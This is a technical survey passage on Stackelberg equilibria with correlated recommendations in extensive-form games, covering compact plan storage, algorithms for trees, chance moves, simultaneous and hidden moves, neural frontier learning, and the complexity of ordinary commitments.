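### Storing a plan compactly

A lottery over pairs of complete strategies is unwieldy, since twenty two-way choices for each player give about a trillion pairs. Bošanský and colleagues proved a lemma that there is always some SEFCE that can be described more simply, by probabilities for the moves at each position and a rule that the leader switches to punishment after any disobedience. In this example, forty probabilities are enough to describe what happens while the follower obeys.

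The proof for games where players take turns starts from any SEFCE and rebuilds it in this form:

1. For each position that obedient play can reach, record how often each move follows, as a share of the times that play reaches the position.
2. Let the leader use these shares to draw a fresh move at each position. At her own positions she plays it, and at the follower's she recommends it. If he disobeys, she punishes him for the rest of the game.
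3. The probability of reaching a leaf is now the product of the shares along the path to it and of any chance probabilities. Each share is the probability of the next position divided by the probability of the current one, so the intermediate terms cancel. Every leaf keeps its original probability, and both players keep their expected payoffs.
4. When the follower hears a at s, obeying takes him to sa, and the leaves beyond it are as likely as they were under the original plan. The value of obeying is unchanged. Disobeying with b was worth at least m(sb) to him before and is worth at most m(sb) now. He was willing to obey the original plan, so he is willing to obey this one.

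The last step relies on the game being a tree, where each position can be reached by only one route. A follower who has obeyed so far can therefore work out all his past recommendations from his current position, so remembering them gives him no extra information. If several routes led to the same position, the leader might have promised him different things along each, and a single set of probabilities for that position could not represent those differences.

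In the example's record, the follower always goes on, then goes left or right with equal probability. The leader chooses (4, 0) half the time on the left and always chooses (1, 3) on the right. This would not work as an ordinary commitment because, without the switch to punishment, a follower she told to go left would go right and collect 3.

The leader can also turn the record back into a lottery over complete strategies. Before play, she draws a regular move and a punishing move for each position. Her strategy uses the regular move wherever the follower has obeyed all the recommendations she drew, and the punishing move everywhere else.

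Bošanský and colleagues also state the lemma for concurrent-move games. There, the record needs a probability for each pair of simultaneous moves, which is how their linear program stores a plan. Separate probabilities for each player would not be enough. In the previous section's first game, the leader's best plan used only U-L and D-R, but drawing each player's move independently with the same odds would have produced U-R or D-L about half the time.

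### What the lottery, the delay, the threat and the tie-breaking rule do

The example shows what happens if one part of the plan changes and the leader leaves the rest as it was:

| Change | What the follower does | Leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes on and obeys | 1.5, 2 |
| He learns the draw before his first decision | Leaves if it is left, goes on if it is right | 0.5, 2.5 |
| He never learns the draw | Goes on, then always goes right | 0.5, 2 |
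| The leader does not punish him | Goes on, then always goes right | 1, 3 |
| He breaks ties against her | Leaves | 0, 2 |

In the fourth row, the leader chooses the action that gives her the highest payoff after the follower disobeys. If he goes right when told to go left, the outcome is (1, 3), so he gains by disobeying.

Even if she redesigned the plan after each change, in most cases she couldn't get more than 1. If he learns the draw before his first move, each draw is an ordinary commitment that he knows from the start, and none of those gives her more than 1. If he never learns anything, or if she always recommends the same moves, she has made a single ordinary commitment. Without punishment, she would have to give him 3 on the left to keep him from going right, but the most he can get there is 2. In this game, she therefore needs the lottery, the delay and the threat together to raise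 her payoff.

Zhang and colleagues explain in general how the lottery and the delay work together. Suppose the follower would obey either of two plans from some position onwards, and the leader chooses between them at random without telling him which she has chosen. At each later decision, his expected payoff after a recommendation is an average of what the two plans would give him. Both payoffs meet the threshold for that position, so the average does too, and he still obeys. The leader can therefore blend any two such plans in any proportion. At earlier decisions, only the blend has to meet the threshold. In the example, the follower would obey a plan that always recommends left at his second decision but not at his first, where it is worth 1 to him and leaving is worth 2. If the leader blends it equally with a plan that always recommends right, the follower obeys at both decisions.

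The tie-breaking rule matters much less in this game. The follower is indifferent about going on and about going left, but the leader can remove both ties with one small change. If she chooses (4, 0) on the left with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5, going left gives her 1.96 and him 1.02. He then strictly prefers to obey when she recommends left. He also strictly prefers going on, which is worth 2.01 to him, to leaving. She gets 1.48, and she can get as close to 1.5 as she likes by making the change smaller.

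Not every tie is so cheap to remove. Bošanský (2018), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium*, distinguishes a strong equilibrium, in which ties go the leader's way, from a weak one, in which they go against her. His example is a one-shot game, shown here with a row for each of the follower's moves and the leader's payoff first:

| Follower's move | Leader plays U | Leader plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 4 | 8, 4 |
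| **b** | 6, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **c** | 9, 0 | 3, 6 |
| **d** | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |
| **e** | 7, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, she commits to U, he picks e, and she gets 7. But he can always get 4 from a or b, and e never gives him more than 4, so she can't make him strictly prefer it. If he breaks ties against her, she does best by playing U slightly less than a third of the time. He then strictly prefers c, and her payoff approaches 5 without reaching it. Favourable tie-breaking is therefore worth 2 to her in this game. Most work on SEFCE assumes it, so the results describe what a leader can achieve when the follower is willing to help her as long as doing so doesn't lower his own payoff.

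### Why recommendations can't hurt the leader

Any ordinary commitment can serve as a recommendation plan. The leader keeps her strategy and always recommends the moves in the follower's best pure reply to it. The follower learns nothing from advice that never varies, and the advice is already his best reply, so he obeys and both players get what they got before. The SEFCE is the leader's best plan from a set that includes all such plans, so she does at least as well with it as with her best ordinary commitment.

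Čermák and colleagues make the same point by writing the lottery as a table, with a row for each of the leader's strategies and a column for each of the follower's. Ordinary commitments are the tables with probability in only one column. The plan in the example spreads its probability over two columns, which produces the extra half unit. Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld, in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, restate the result about ordinary commitments for games with hidden moves.

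As with correlated equilibrium in one-shot games, a SEFCE also gives the leader at least as much as any EFCE, because her own obedience conditions no longer apply. In the example, no mediator could get her more than 1 without commitment. If the follower went left, she would take (4, 0) whatever the mediator advised, since she moves last and nobody could punish her. The follower would therefore expect 0 on the left and never go there.

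The follower has no such guarantee. He gets 3 under the leader's best ordinary commitment but 2 under the SEFCE, so he loses one unit while she gains half a unit. But she can't reduce his payoff below 2 as long as he can leave.

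## 2015 to 2023: computing the best plan when moves are visible

Bošanský and colleagues also gave algorithms for finding the leader's best plan. If players take turns on a tree and see every move, a computer can find the best recommendation plan in one pass from the leaves up to the root and one pass back down. The method also handles chance moves, which make the best ordinary commitment NP-hard to find.

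### The upward pass

On the way up, the computer works out a set for each position, containing every payoff pair that the leader can bring about from there. It uses three rules:

- At a leaf, the set contains only that leaf's payoffs.
- At a leader's position, the computer combines the sets of all the branches and adds every average of pairs in them, since she can reach any average by mixing. The result is the convex hull, the smallest shape without gaps or dents that contains all the branches' sets.
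- At a follower's position, the computer first cuts each branch's set. It removes the pairs that give him less than the highest punishment value among the other branches. It then takes the convex hull of what remains.

The last step is the only real change from Letchford and Conitzer's method for ordinary commitments. Under an ordinary commitment, the follower picks one branch, so the leader can use a pair from any one branch but not an average of pairs from different branches. With recommendations, she can send him into different branches on different draws.

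The previous section's example, in which recommendations raised the leader's payoff from 1 to 1.5, shows the effect. The follower leaves or goes on, then goes left or right, and the leader ends the game. The table lists the corners of each set, with her payoff first:

| Position | Cut | Corners of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, on the left | None | (4, 0), (0, 2) |
| Leader, on the right | None | (0, 1), (1, 3) |
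| Follower's second decision | Left must give him at least 1, right at least 0 | (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) |
| Follower's first decision | Going on must give him at least 2, leaving at least 1 | (1.5, 2), (0, 2), (1, 3) |

The cut on the left shortens the line from (4, 0) to (0, 2), so it now starts at (2, 1). The convex hull then joins (2, 1) to (1, 3), which lies on the right. The cut at the first decision crosses this new edge at its midpoint, (1.5, 2), and no remaining pair is better for the leader.

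Without recommendations, the set at the second decision would be two separate line segments, one from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and one from (0, 1) to (1, 3). Keeping only the points whose second coordinate is at least 2 leaves the point (0, 2) and the segment from (0.5, 2) to (1, 3), so the leader could get at most 1.

### The downward pass

The upward pass finds the best payoff pair but not the plan that achieves it. The computer builds the plan by starting at the root with the best pair as its target and working out how the branches can produce it. The target always lies on the edge of the set, so the computer needs to average at most two pairs. The weights in the average become the probabilities of the leader's moves or recommendations, and the two pairs become the targets for the next positions.

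In the example, the target (1.5, 2) comes entirely from going on, so the leader always recommends going on. At the second decision, the target is an equal mixture of (2, 1) on the left and (1, 3) on the right, so she recommends each direction half the time. Repeating the step on each side gives the rest of the plan from the previous section. For every branch she does not recommend, the computer adds the harshest punishment. The output is a plan in the compact form described earlier.

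The running time is at most proportional to S · Z, where S is the number of decision positions and Z is the number of leaves. The computer visits each decision position once in each direction, and the work there grows no faster than the number of leaves because it stores only the corners that describe the leader's best trade-offs. Each cut adds at most one of these corners and removes at least one, so the set at a position never has more of these corners than there are leaves below that position.

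Letchford gives a bound of S · Z² for ordinary commitments on the same trees. The sets for ordinary commitments can have gaps, so the algorithm stores separate line segments, and there can be almost as many segments as pairs of leaves. For a tree with 1,000 decision positions and 1,001 leaves, the bound is about a billion, compared with about a million for the S · Z bound with recommendations. Recommendations therefore make the leader's problem easier even where both versions are tractable.

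### Chance moves and the knapsack game

At a chance move, the leader can plan separately for each outcome. Each possible payoff pair is an average of one pair from each branch, weighted by the chance probabilities. The set of all such averages is called a Minkowski sum. For convex sets in two dimensions, a computer can find it quickly by sorting the edges of the branches' sets by slope and laying them end to end. Bošanský and colleagues proved that the running time is still at most proportional to S · Z.

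Letchford's proof that chance moves make ordinary commitment hard uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 3 and there are two items, worth 5 and 4, each with a weight of 2. The corresponding game has four steps:

1. The follower stays out, which pays (0, −3), or enters.
2. If he enters, a fair coin selects item 1 or item 2.
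3. He hands over the item or refuses. Handing over item 1 pays (10, −4), and handing over item 2 pays (8, −4).
4. If he refuses, the leader chooses between (0, 0) and (0, −4).

The payoffs are twice the items' values and weights because each item comes up only half the time. The weight limit is the most the follower is willing to lose on average.

Under an ordinary commitment, the leader can get an item only by threatening the follower that she will choose (0, −4) for certain if he refuses. He then loses 4 either way and breaks the tie in her favour. If the threat is any weaker, he refuses. If she threatens him over both items, he loses 4 by entering, so he stays out. She can therefore threaten him over only one item, and she chooses item 1, so he loses 2 on average and she gets 5.

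With recommendations, she can also get item 2 half the time. She always tells him to hand over item 1. If item 2 comes up, she flips another fair coin. On heads she tells him to hand it over and threatens (0, −4) if he refuses. On tails she tells him to refuse and then chooses (0, 0). He obeys each recommendation, since disobeying would never leave him with more than −4. If he enters, he loses on average 2 from item 1 and 1 from item 2, a total of 3, the same as if he stays out. He enters, and she gets 5 + 2 = 7 on average.

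The second coin has to stay secret until item 2 comes up. If the leader tossed it before play and showed him the result, the outcome would be different:

| Result of the second coin | His payoff from entering | What he does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: she wants both items | −4 | Stays out | 0 |
| Tails: she wants only item 1 | −2 | Enters | 5 |

If the follower knew the result, the leader would average 2.5, less than with the best ordinary commitment. When he doesn't know it, he enters either way, and her payoffs of 9 and 5 average 7.

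Choosing whole items is NP-hard in general, but the problem is easy when items can be split, because one can take them in order of value per unit of weight until the limit is reached, splitting at most one. The convex-set algorithm does the same thing. In this game, the set for item 1 has an edge from (0, 0) to (10, −4), and the set for item 2 has one from (0, 0) to (8, −4). Halving both edges and joining them end to end, with the better ratio first, gives a path from (0, 0) to (5, −2) and then to (9, −4). The follower's limit of −3 cuts this path at (7, −3).

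Under an ordinary commitment, the leader must either threaten the follower over a whole item or give it up. With 20 items, she has more than a million combinations to consider, while the corresponding path for recommendations has only 20 edges. Recommendations let her use a plan that is better than the best whole-item solution and easier to find, but they don't give her a fast way to solve the whole-item problem itself.

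The numbers in this game depend on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour, since he loses 4 whether he hands over an item or is punished. Making the punishment slightly worse than −4 would remove the tie and change little else.

### When both players move at once

The simple cut doesn't work in a concurrent-move game, where the follower can learn something about the leader's simultaneous move from a recommendation. Bošanský and colleagues instead find the best plan with a single linear program for the whole game tree.

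For each position s, the program has a variable P(s), which is the probability that play reaches s if the follower obeys. A second variable, V(s), is his expected payoff from s onwards multiplied by P(s). Write sac for the position that follows when the leader plays a and the follower plays c at s, and m for his punishment value. The program maximises the sum of P(z) · u(z) over all leaves z, where u(z) is the leader's payoff, subject to these conditions:

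- P is 1 at the root and never negative.
- At each position where the players move, P(s) equals the sum of P over the positions that can come next.
- At a chance move, P(s) is divided among the next positions in the fixed proportions.
- V at a leaf is P times the follower's payoff there, and V at any other position is the sum of V over the next positions.
- For every position s, recommendation c and alternative d, Σ V(sac) ≥ Σ P(sac) · m(sad), where both sums run over the leader's moves a.

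The last line is the obedience condition. The left side is what the follower gets by obeying, summed over the draws where he hears c at s. The right side is what he gets by playing d instead on the same draws, so it uses the same probabilities P(sac). The leader still plays the a she drew, because she can't react to a move made at the same moment, but she punishes him from the next position onwards.

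For example, take the 2012 game in which the follower can leave with 1 or go on to a table where the leader wants U-L. Writing P(UL) for the probability of reaching that outcome, and similarly for the others, the conditions for L, R and going on are:

- 0.1 · P(UL) ≥ 2 · P(DL)
- 2 · P(DR) ≥ 0.1 · P(UR)
- 0.1 · P(UL) + 2 · P(DR) ≥ P(UL) + P(UR) + P(DL) + P(DR)

The leader gets 2 · P(UL). The best solution sets P(UL) to 10/19 and P(DR) to 9/19, which is the plan found earlier.

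The program is smaller than von Stengel and Forges's program for EFCE, whose size grows with the square of the number of courses of action. It can be smaller because disobedience takes play to a different part of the tree, where the leader always does the same thing. The computer works out all the punishment values in advance, from the leaves upwards, and enters them as constants. The program can be solved in polynomial time and allows chance moves.

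Ordinary commitment is NP-hard in these games even without chance moves, because the leader's own randomisation can replace them. In Bošanský and colleagues' proof, the leader has one opening row for each knapsack item. The follower can enter, which leads to the item for the row she played, or bet on one of the rows. With two items and a limit of 3, a bet might give him 97 if it is right and −103 if it is wrong. If she plays each row half the time, either bet gives him −3 on average, the same as staying out in the previous game. If she plays one row 51% of the time, betting on it gives him −1 on average, so entering becomes less attractive by comparison.

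The bets therefore give her an incentive to move towards equal probabilities, and she again has to choose which items to threaten him over. The full proof includes enough small items to fill any spare capacity, because without them a leader below the weight limit could gain a little by favouring her most valuable row.

### What is easy and what is hard

The table combines Bošanský and colleagues' results with the earlier results they list. S and Z are again the numbers of decision positions and leaves, and the formulas show how the running time grows.

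| Game | Pure commitment | Ordinary mixed commitment | Recommendation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, tree, no chance | S · (S + Z) | S · Z² | S · Z |
| Turns, tree, chance | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | S · Z |
| Turns, merging paths, no chance | S · (S + Z) | NP-hard | Open |
| Simultaneous moves, tree | Not covered | NP-hard | Polynomial |

"Easy to approximate" means that an algorithm can get within any chosen margin ε of the leader's best payoff, in time that grows with 1/ε³ for mixed commitments and 1/ε² for pure ones. The algorithm rounds the leader's payoffs but not the follower's, because a tiny error in the follower's payoffs could change his decision. Bošanský and colleagues conjecture that no such algorithm exists for ordinary commitment with simultaneous moves.

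For pure commitments on graphs with merging paths, a newer algorithm improves on Letchford's method by a factor of Z. Letchford's method tests the outcomes one at a time, starting with the leader's favourite. The newer algorithm computes the minimum payoff the follower must receive for play to reach each position, handling all positions at once. It then picks the leader's best outcome among those that give the follower at least the required minimum.

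### Merging paths and memory

An earlier version of Bošanský and colleagues' paper included a theorem that finding the best recommendation plan is NP-hard when different paths can lead to the same position, the case marked "open" in the table. A footnote in a later preprint withdraws the theorem because of an error in its proof and describes the question as open, but the discussion at the end of that preprint still refers to the hardness result as if it stood. The journal version, published in 2017, has the same title, so the versions are easy to confuse when citing the result.

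The open question is about leaders without memory. A leader with memory could treat the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of each position for every route to it. The tree might be enormous, but all copies of a position have the same continuations and therefore the same set of achievable payoffs, so the computer only has to work out that set once for each position.

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* uses this idea for graphs without chance moves. Both players see a memory state, which changes as play proceeds. Some states specify the follower's next move. If he makes a different move, the memory switches permanently to a "red flag" state, in which the leader punishes him. The number of memory states grows only in proportion to the number of positions.

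The paper's main example, slightly simplified here, shows how memory can replace recommendations:

1. The follower leaves, which pays (0, 5), or goes on.
2. The leader makes one of two opening moves, both of which lead to the same position.
3. The follower goes left or right.
4. The leader ends the game. On the left she chooses between (3, 4) and (4, 0), and on the right between (1, 6) and (0, 0).

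Without memory, the leader can't give the follower 5 on the left, so she has to let him go right and reward him there with (1, 6), which gives her 1. With memory, she flips a fair coin to choose her opening move. After one opening, she will reward him with (3, 4) if he goes left and punish him if he goes right. After the other, she will reward him with (1, 6) if he goes right and punish him if he goes left. Going on then gives him 5 on average, the same as leaving, and gives her 2 on average. Her opening move doesn't change the available payoffs, but he can use it to work out which way to go.

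The paper extends the method to graphs where play can return to an earlier position, as long as no payoff is negative. The leader can then signal by going round a loop once or twice before moving on. Play never needs to visit a position more than twice, because two different histories are enough to produce any average of two payoff pairs.

The leader can use memory to signal only if she has a suitable move before the follower's decision. In the 1.5 example she has no such move, so memory can't raise her payoff above 1. But the paper's upward pass, as written, would give 1.5, because it averages payoff pairs at the follower's positions without checking that the leader can signal. The algorithm therefore seems to suit a leader who can also send recommendations better than one who has only memory.

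The same difference appears in games with chance moves. Finding the best commitment with memory is NP-hard once chance moves are allowed, because the knapsack game is a tree, where each position has only one possible history and remembering it doesn't help. Recommendations do help, as the increase from 5 to 7 showed.

Zhang and colleagues use actual recommendations in stochastic games where players take turns, so their games allow both chance moves and repeated positions. For each position and move, a curve shows the best trade-off between the two players' payoffs. They compare this curve to the Q-function in reinforcement learning, which gives each move in each state a single value. The curves never bend inward because, as in the previous section, the leader can mix any two plans that the follower would obey. The remaining task is to evaluate the curves efficiently while respecting the follower's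 thresholds.

### Learning the frontier with neural networks

All these algorithms must visit every position, which is impossible in very large games. Programs for games such as chess avoid this by training a neural network to estimate the value of a position from its features. Ling and colleagues adapted this approach to recommendation plans in turn-based games without hidden moves.

In a zero-sum game, the network only has to estimate one number for each position. Here it has to estimate what Ling and colleagues call the enforceable payoff frontier, which gives the leader's highest payoff for each amount she might promise the follower. They prove that no simpler summary of a position is enough. In the previous section's example, if the follower could get k by leaving, the leader's best payoff was (9 − 11k)/2. To give the right answer for every k, a summary of the position after he stays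 would have to contain the whole frontier between −1 and 1.

The network represents a frontier as a few points (eight in the experiments) joined by straight lines. During training, it predicts the frontier at a position and at each position that can follow. The computer applies the cutting and merging rules to the later frontiers, compares the result with the prediction for the earlier position, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. During play, the computer carries out the downward pass one step at a time, only for positions the game reaches.

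#### Promises that go wrong

Small errors in a learned frontier can cause large losses for the leader. Suppose the follower can stay or leave, and leaving gives payoffs of (−10, 0), with the leader's listed first. If he stays, the leader can randomise between (10, −1) and a later outcome that gives (−1, 0.98). The network slightly overestimates his payoff from the later outcome as 1. A fair coin between the two then seems to give him 0, just enough to make him stay, and her 4.5. His true expected payoff is −0.01, so he leaves and she gets −10. With an accurate estimate, she could have changed the odds slightly and received about 4.44.

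Now suppose the leader could give the follower a payoff of exactly 1, but only through an outcome that pays her −30. She could keep her promise, but the fair coin would then be worth −10 to her instead of 4.5. Her true frontier drops from −1 to −30 as his payoff rises from 0.98 to 1, and the network's estimate does not capture this drop.

Ling and colleagues deal with impossible promises by designing the network to produce only frontiers between two limits. They supply these limits for each position: the follower's punishment value and the highest payoff he could get if both players cooperated. To avoid promises that sharply reduce the leader's payoff, they measure error by the largest gap between two frontiers at any point, because missing a narrow drop would barely change the average gap. In practice they train on the sum of the squared gaps at the corners of both frontiers, which is easier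 to minimise and still penalises a large gap anywhere.

#### What the method guarantees

If the limits are exact, the follower is always willing to obey, however badly the network has learned the leader's payoffs. Training errors can still lower the leader's payoff. A researcher can therefore evaluate a plan by simulating obedient play, without searching for profitable ways to disobey.

An accurate network also limits the leader's loss. If the gap is at most ε at every position and the game is D moves deep, she gets within 2εD of her best possible payoff. For instance, a maximum gap of 0.01 in a game 50 moves deep lowers her payoff by at most 1. But Ling and colleagues found that training very rarely produces a small gap at every position, so they stopped after a fixed number of steps. For the large games in their experiments, the test results are therefore better evidence of the plans' quality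 than the theorem.

#### Tantrum

Their first test game, Tantrum, repeats the same short exchange for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the follower either gives in, with payoffs of (1, −q) to the leader and follower respectively, or refuses. If he refuses, the leader either lets it pass, with payoffs of (0, 0), or throws a tantrum, with payoffs of (−1, −1). Without commitment she would never throw a tantrum, so he would never give in. When q is greater than 1, threatening a single tantrum isn't enough to make him give in, and she has to threaten tantrums in all the remaining rounds.

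With three rounds and q = 2, her best plan is to recommend that the follower give in for certain in round 1, with probability 1/2 in round 2, and never in round 3. If he obeys, he loses 2 + 1 = 3 on average, the same as he would lose from three tantrums. If he is told to give in again in round 2, he loses another 2 by obeying, the same as from the two remaining tantrums. He therefore obeys throughout, and she gets 1.5. With an ordinary commitment she can get only 1, because he would know before round 1 whether he would give in again in round 2.

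If q rises from 2 to 2.1, two tantrums are no longer enough to make the follower give in during round 2, and the leader's best payoff drops from 1.5 to 1. The leader therefore does best to recommend giving in early, while many rounds remain to punish him.

Ling and colleagues trained the network on a version with 25 rounds and more than a trillion positions, using five values of q between 1.5 and 6.7. The leader's best payoff is 25/q, which ranges from about 16.7 down to 3.7, so they could compare the learned plans with the true optimum even though the tree was too large for any computer to search. The learned plans were close to optimal. At some positions the network's frontier was badly wrong, but the recommended move was still the right one.

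In a harder version, the payoffs for giving in varied from round to round, and the network had to handle payoffs unseen in training. On 100 new sets of payoffs for each game length, it was close to optimal in short games. It did worse in longer games but still much better than a greedy strategy, which recommended giving in whenever enough punishment remained. The network also did well in short games when Ling and colleagues raised the average payoff at stake from 2 to 5 without retraining it.

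#### Resource Collection

In the other test game, the players start at the centre of a grid and take turns to move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each cell contains two resources, which the first player to arrive collects for a common pool. Each player cares about only one of the resources. The leader can recommend a route to the follower and threaten to stay put for the rest of the game if he ignores it.

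The learned plans were again close to optimal on ten maps with 49 cells, where the exact solution was available for comparison. A version with 81 cells and more moves was too big to solve exactly, but the learned plans gave the leader a significantly higher payoff than a simple strategy of collecting her own resource and letting the follower respond.

In both games the harshest punishment is obvious: a tantrum in every round or a permanent strike. In other games, it may be hard to find. Ling and colleagues show that the leader can use a weaker punishment and still ensure that the follower obeys, if she knows how well he can respond to it. However, she then has to promise him more than necessary, and the bound on her loss compared with the best plan no longer applies. The theory guarantees only that she will get roughly what the network predicted at the start of the game.

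## 2016 onwards: hidden moves, chance and several followers

The 2015 algorithms require the leader to see each of the follower's moves as soon as he makes it. If he disobeys her recommendation, she notices and punishes him from the next position on. When he can move in secret, she may notice late or never, and until she does, she keeps playing the part of the plan that goes with the recommendation he ignored.

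### Disobedience that the leader cannot see

The example in which recommendations earn the leader 1.5 shows how much she can lose when she cannot see the follower's moves. The follower either leaves, which gives (0, 2), or goes on and then picks left or right. Suppose the leader can no longer see which he picked and has only two actions, X and Y. X gives (4, 0) after left and (1, 3) after right. Y gives (0, 2) after left and (0, 1) after right. These four outcomes are the same as before.

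Her old plan recommended left or right according to a fair coin. The advice to go right still works, because she then presses X, which gives him 3 if he obeys and 0 if he doesn't. The advice to go left fails because she had planned to toss a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 2) if he went left, and threatened (0, 1) if he went right. This requires her to press X half the time if he is on the left and never if he is on the right, but she doesn't know where he is. If she presses X half the time regardless, he gets 1 on average on the left and 2 on the right, so he disobeys.

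To keep him on the left, she has to press Y at least three times as often as X. She then gets at most 1 on average on the left, and she never gets more than 1 on the right, so no plan gives her more than the 1 she could get by committing to X and saying nothing.

A secret move just before the end amounts to a simultaneous move, so the 2015 program for concurrent-move games could solve this version. But that program works only if the leader learns what happened in each stage before the next begins. In a search game that Čermák and colleagues used as a test, she can go much longer without knowing what the follower did. An intruder crosses a graph towards one of three targets while the leader's two patrols try to catch him. The patrols see only the tracks he leaves, and he can use a turn to erase them. A patrol that finds no tracks can't tell whether he took the recommended route and erased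 them or went somewhere else.

When moves are hidden, the leader can punish the follower for disobeying a recommendation only if she observes something that reveals he disobeyed. Otherwise, the obedience condition has to compare his payoff from obeying with his payoff from disobeying while she continues as if he had obeyed.

### The correlation plan

The compact record from 2015, which stores one set of odds per position and a rule for punishment, no longer works because the leader may not know when to apply the rule. Čermák and colleagues returned to von Stengel and Forges's correlation plan, which is built from courses of action. A course lists the moves one player has made so far. For a leader's course σ and a follower's course τ, the entry p(σ, τ) is the probability that the lottery draws a strategy for the leader containing every move in σ and advice for the follower containing every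 move in τ.

Here is the correlation plan for the original example, in which the leader sees everything. The columns show what she has recommended so far, and the rows show what she has drawn for herself. The table omits the column for leaving, which contains only zeros.

| Leader's course | Start | Go on | Go on, left | Go on, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) on the left | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
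| (0, 2) on the left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 3) on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 for (4, 0) in the last column is the probability that the leader recommends right and would choose (4, 0) if the follower went left instead. She never carries out this threat if he obeys, but he needs the probability to work out his expected payoff from disobeying.

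The table is no smaller than the lottery in a game this tiny, but it grows much more slowly. If each player has twenty two-way choices, each has only 41 courses of action, counting the empty one, so the table has at most 1,681 entries instead of a trillion.

The table can also leave out some pairs of leader and follower courses. In Čermák and colleagues' version of the example, if the follower leaves, he faces another decision and then a threat by the leader. Once he is choosing between left and right, that threat can no longer affect him, so the table needs no entry that pairs it with the advice to go left. A pair is relevant if the leader's course leads to some position at or after the information set where the follower makes the last move of his course. Before the follower has made any move, all the leader's courses are relevant.

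### The program line by line

Write u(σ, τ) and v(σ, τ) for the leader's and the follower's payoffs at the leaf where the two courses meet, or 0 if they don't meet at one. The program maximises

Σ p(σ, τ) · u(σ, τ)

over all relevant pairs. In the table, two leaves contribute to this sum. (4, 0) on the left gives 0.25 · 4 = 1 and (1, 3) on the right gives 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The constraints are as follows:

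1. **Start.** The entry for the two empty courses is 1, and every other entry lies between 0 and 1.
2. **The leader's moves.** At each of her information sets, the entry for the course leading there equals the sum of the entries for its continuations, in every relevant column. In the last column, 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 on the left and 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 on the right.
3. **The follower's moves.** The same holds across the columns. For (4, 0) on the left, the 0.75 under "go on" splits into 0.25 and 0.5.
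4. **The value of obeying.** For each of his courses τ, a variable W(τ) adds up his payoffs at the leaves he reaches by τ and the values of the recommendations that can come next. Here W is 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right, so it is 2 for going on.
5. **The value of disobeying.** Suppose the last advice he heard completes the course τ, and he is now choosing for himself at an information set I, which he reached by his own course ρ. A variable D(I, τ) must satisfy, for every move d at I,

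   D(I, τ) ≥ Σ p(σ, τ) · v(σ, ρd) + Σ D(I′, τ),

   where the second sum runs over the information sets he can reach next after d.
6. **Obedience.** For every move c that she may recommend at I, W(ρc) = D(I, ρc), so nothing he could do instead is worth more than obeying.

The fifth line deals with hidden moves. Its probabilities come from the advice the follower last heard, because the leader's behaviour depends only on that advice, while its payoffs come from what the follower actually does. The column τ stays fixed for the rest of the game because a follower who disobeys gets no more advice.

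In the example, if he is told to go left and goes right, he gets 0.5 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 0.5, the same as by obeying. If he is told to go right and goes left, he gets 0. If he goes on and then always goes right, whatever she says next, he gets 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2, using the column for "go on", which is also no better than obeying.

The program contains no separate instruction to punish. If the leader can see that the follower went right, her choice there has its own rows, where the plan can include a threat. The version with buttons has only two rows, X and Y, instead of four. In the column for left, the old plan puts 0.25 in each row. The follower gets 0.25 · 0 + 0.25 · 2 = 0.5 by obeying the recommendation to go left and 0.25 · 3 + 0.25 · 1 = 1 by going right, so the program rules out this plan.

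Von Stengel and Forges's theorem shows that in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves, every table that satisfies the first three constraints comes from some lottery. The program therefore finds the leader's best recommendation plan in polynomial time, however many moves are hidden, and it was the first to do so. It is larger than the program for concurrent-move games because it has to record how the leader would behave after each recommendation if the follower deviated from it.

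### Back to ordinary commitment

Čermák and colleagues wanted the program mainly to help find the best ordinary mixed commitment, a different problem that is NP-hard when moves are hidden.

They say that a plan uses inconsistent recommendations if, at some information set, it recommends different moves on different draws. The plan in the table does so at the follower's second decision. A plan without inconsistent recommendations is an ordinary commitment. At each of the follower's decisions, the column before the decision is the sum of the columns after it. If the leader recommends only one move there, only one of the later columns can be non-zero, and it must equal the column before. Every non-zero column therefore assigns the same probabilities to the leader's courses. Dividing the entry for each of her moves by the entry for the course before it gives a single set of probabilities at each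 of her information sets. The recommendations form one pure strategy for the follower, and the obedience constraints make it a best response to those probabilities.

Any ordinary commitment can also serve as a recommendation plan, so the program's maximum is at least the leader's payoff from her best ordinary commitment.

As the 2012 results on stochastic games already implied, this upper bound can be far too high. In the example it is 1.5, while the true value is 1. Čermák and colleagues therefore forbid inconsistent advice step by step:

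1. Solve the program.
2. If the solution gives consistent advice everywhere, it is an ordinary commitment. Keep it if it is the best so far.
3. Otherwise, add constraints that remove the inconsistency at one or more information sets, and put the restricted programs on a list. Each carries an upper bound on its value.
4. Take the program with the highest bound from the list and repeat. Stop when no bound on the list exceeds the best commitment found.

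In the example, the first solution is worth 1.5 and mixes left and right at one decision. One restricted program allows only left there, and another allows only right. These give the two ordinary commitments compared earlier, worth 0 and 1, so the search ends after three programs.

Step 3 has three variants. The first, used in this walk-through, takes the inconsistent information set closest to the root and creates a separate linear program for each move available there. Starting near the root avoids restricting decisions that play may never reach once the earlier advice is settled. The second variant uses the same information set but keeps a single program. It gives each move that the plan had mixed a switch, a variable that must be 0 or 1. Only one switch can be on, and a move can have a positive probability only if its switch is on. The third variant adds these switches at every inconsistent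 information set. Switches turn a linear program into a mixed-integer program, which is much harder to solve in the worst case, but good commercial solvers exist.

### How fast the search is

The benchmark was a mixed-integer program that Bošanský and Čermák had published a year earlier. In the version in Bošanský's lecture slides, a binary variable turns each of the follower's possible courses of action on or off. Other variables measure how far each course falls short of his best reply, and a course can be turned on only if its shortfall is zero. The new search adds binary variables only where recommendations turn out to be inconsistent.

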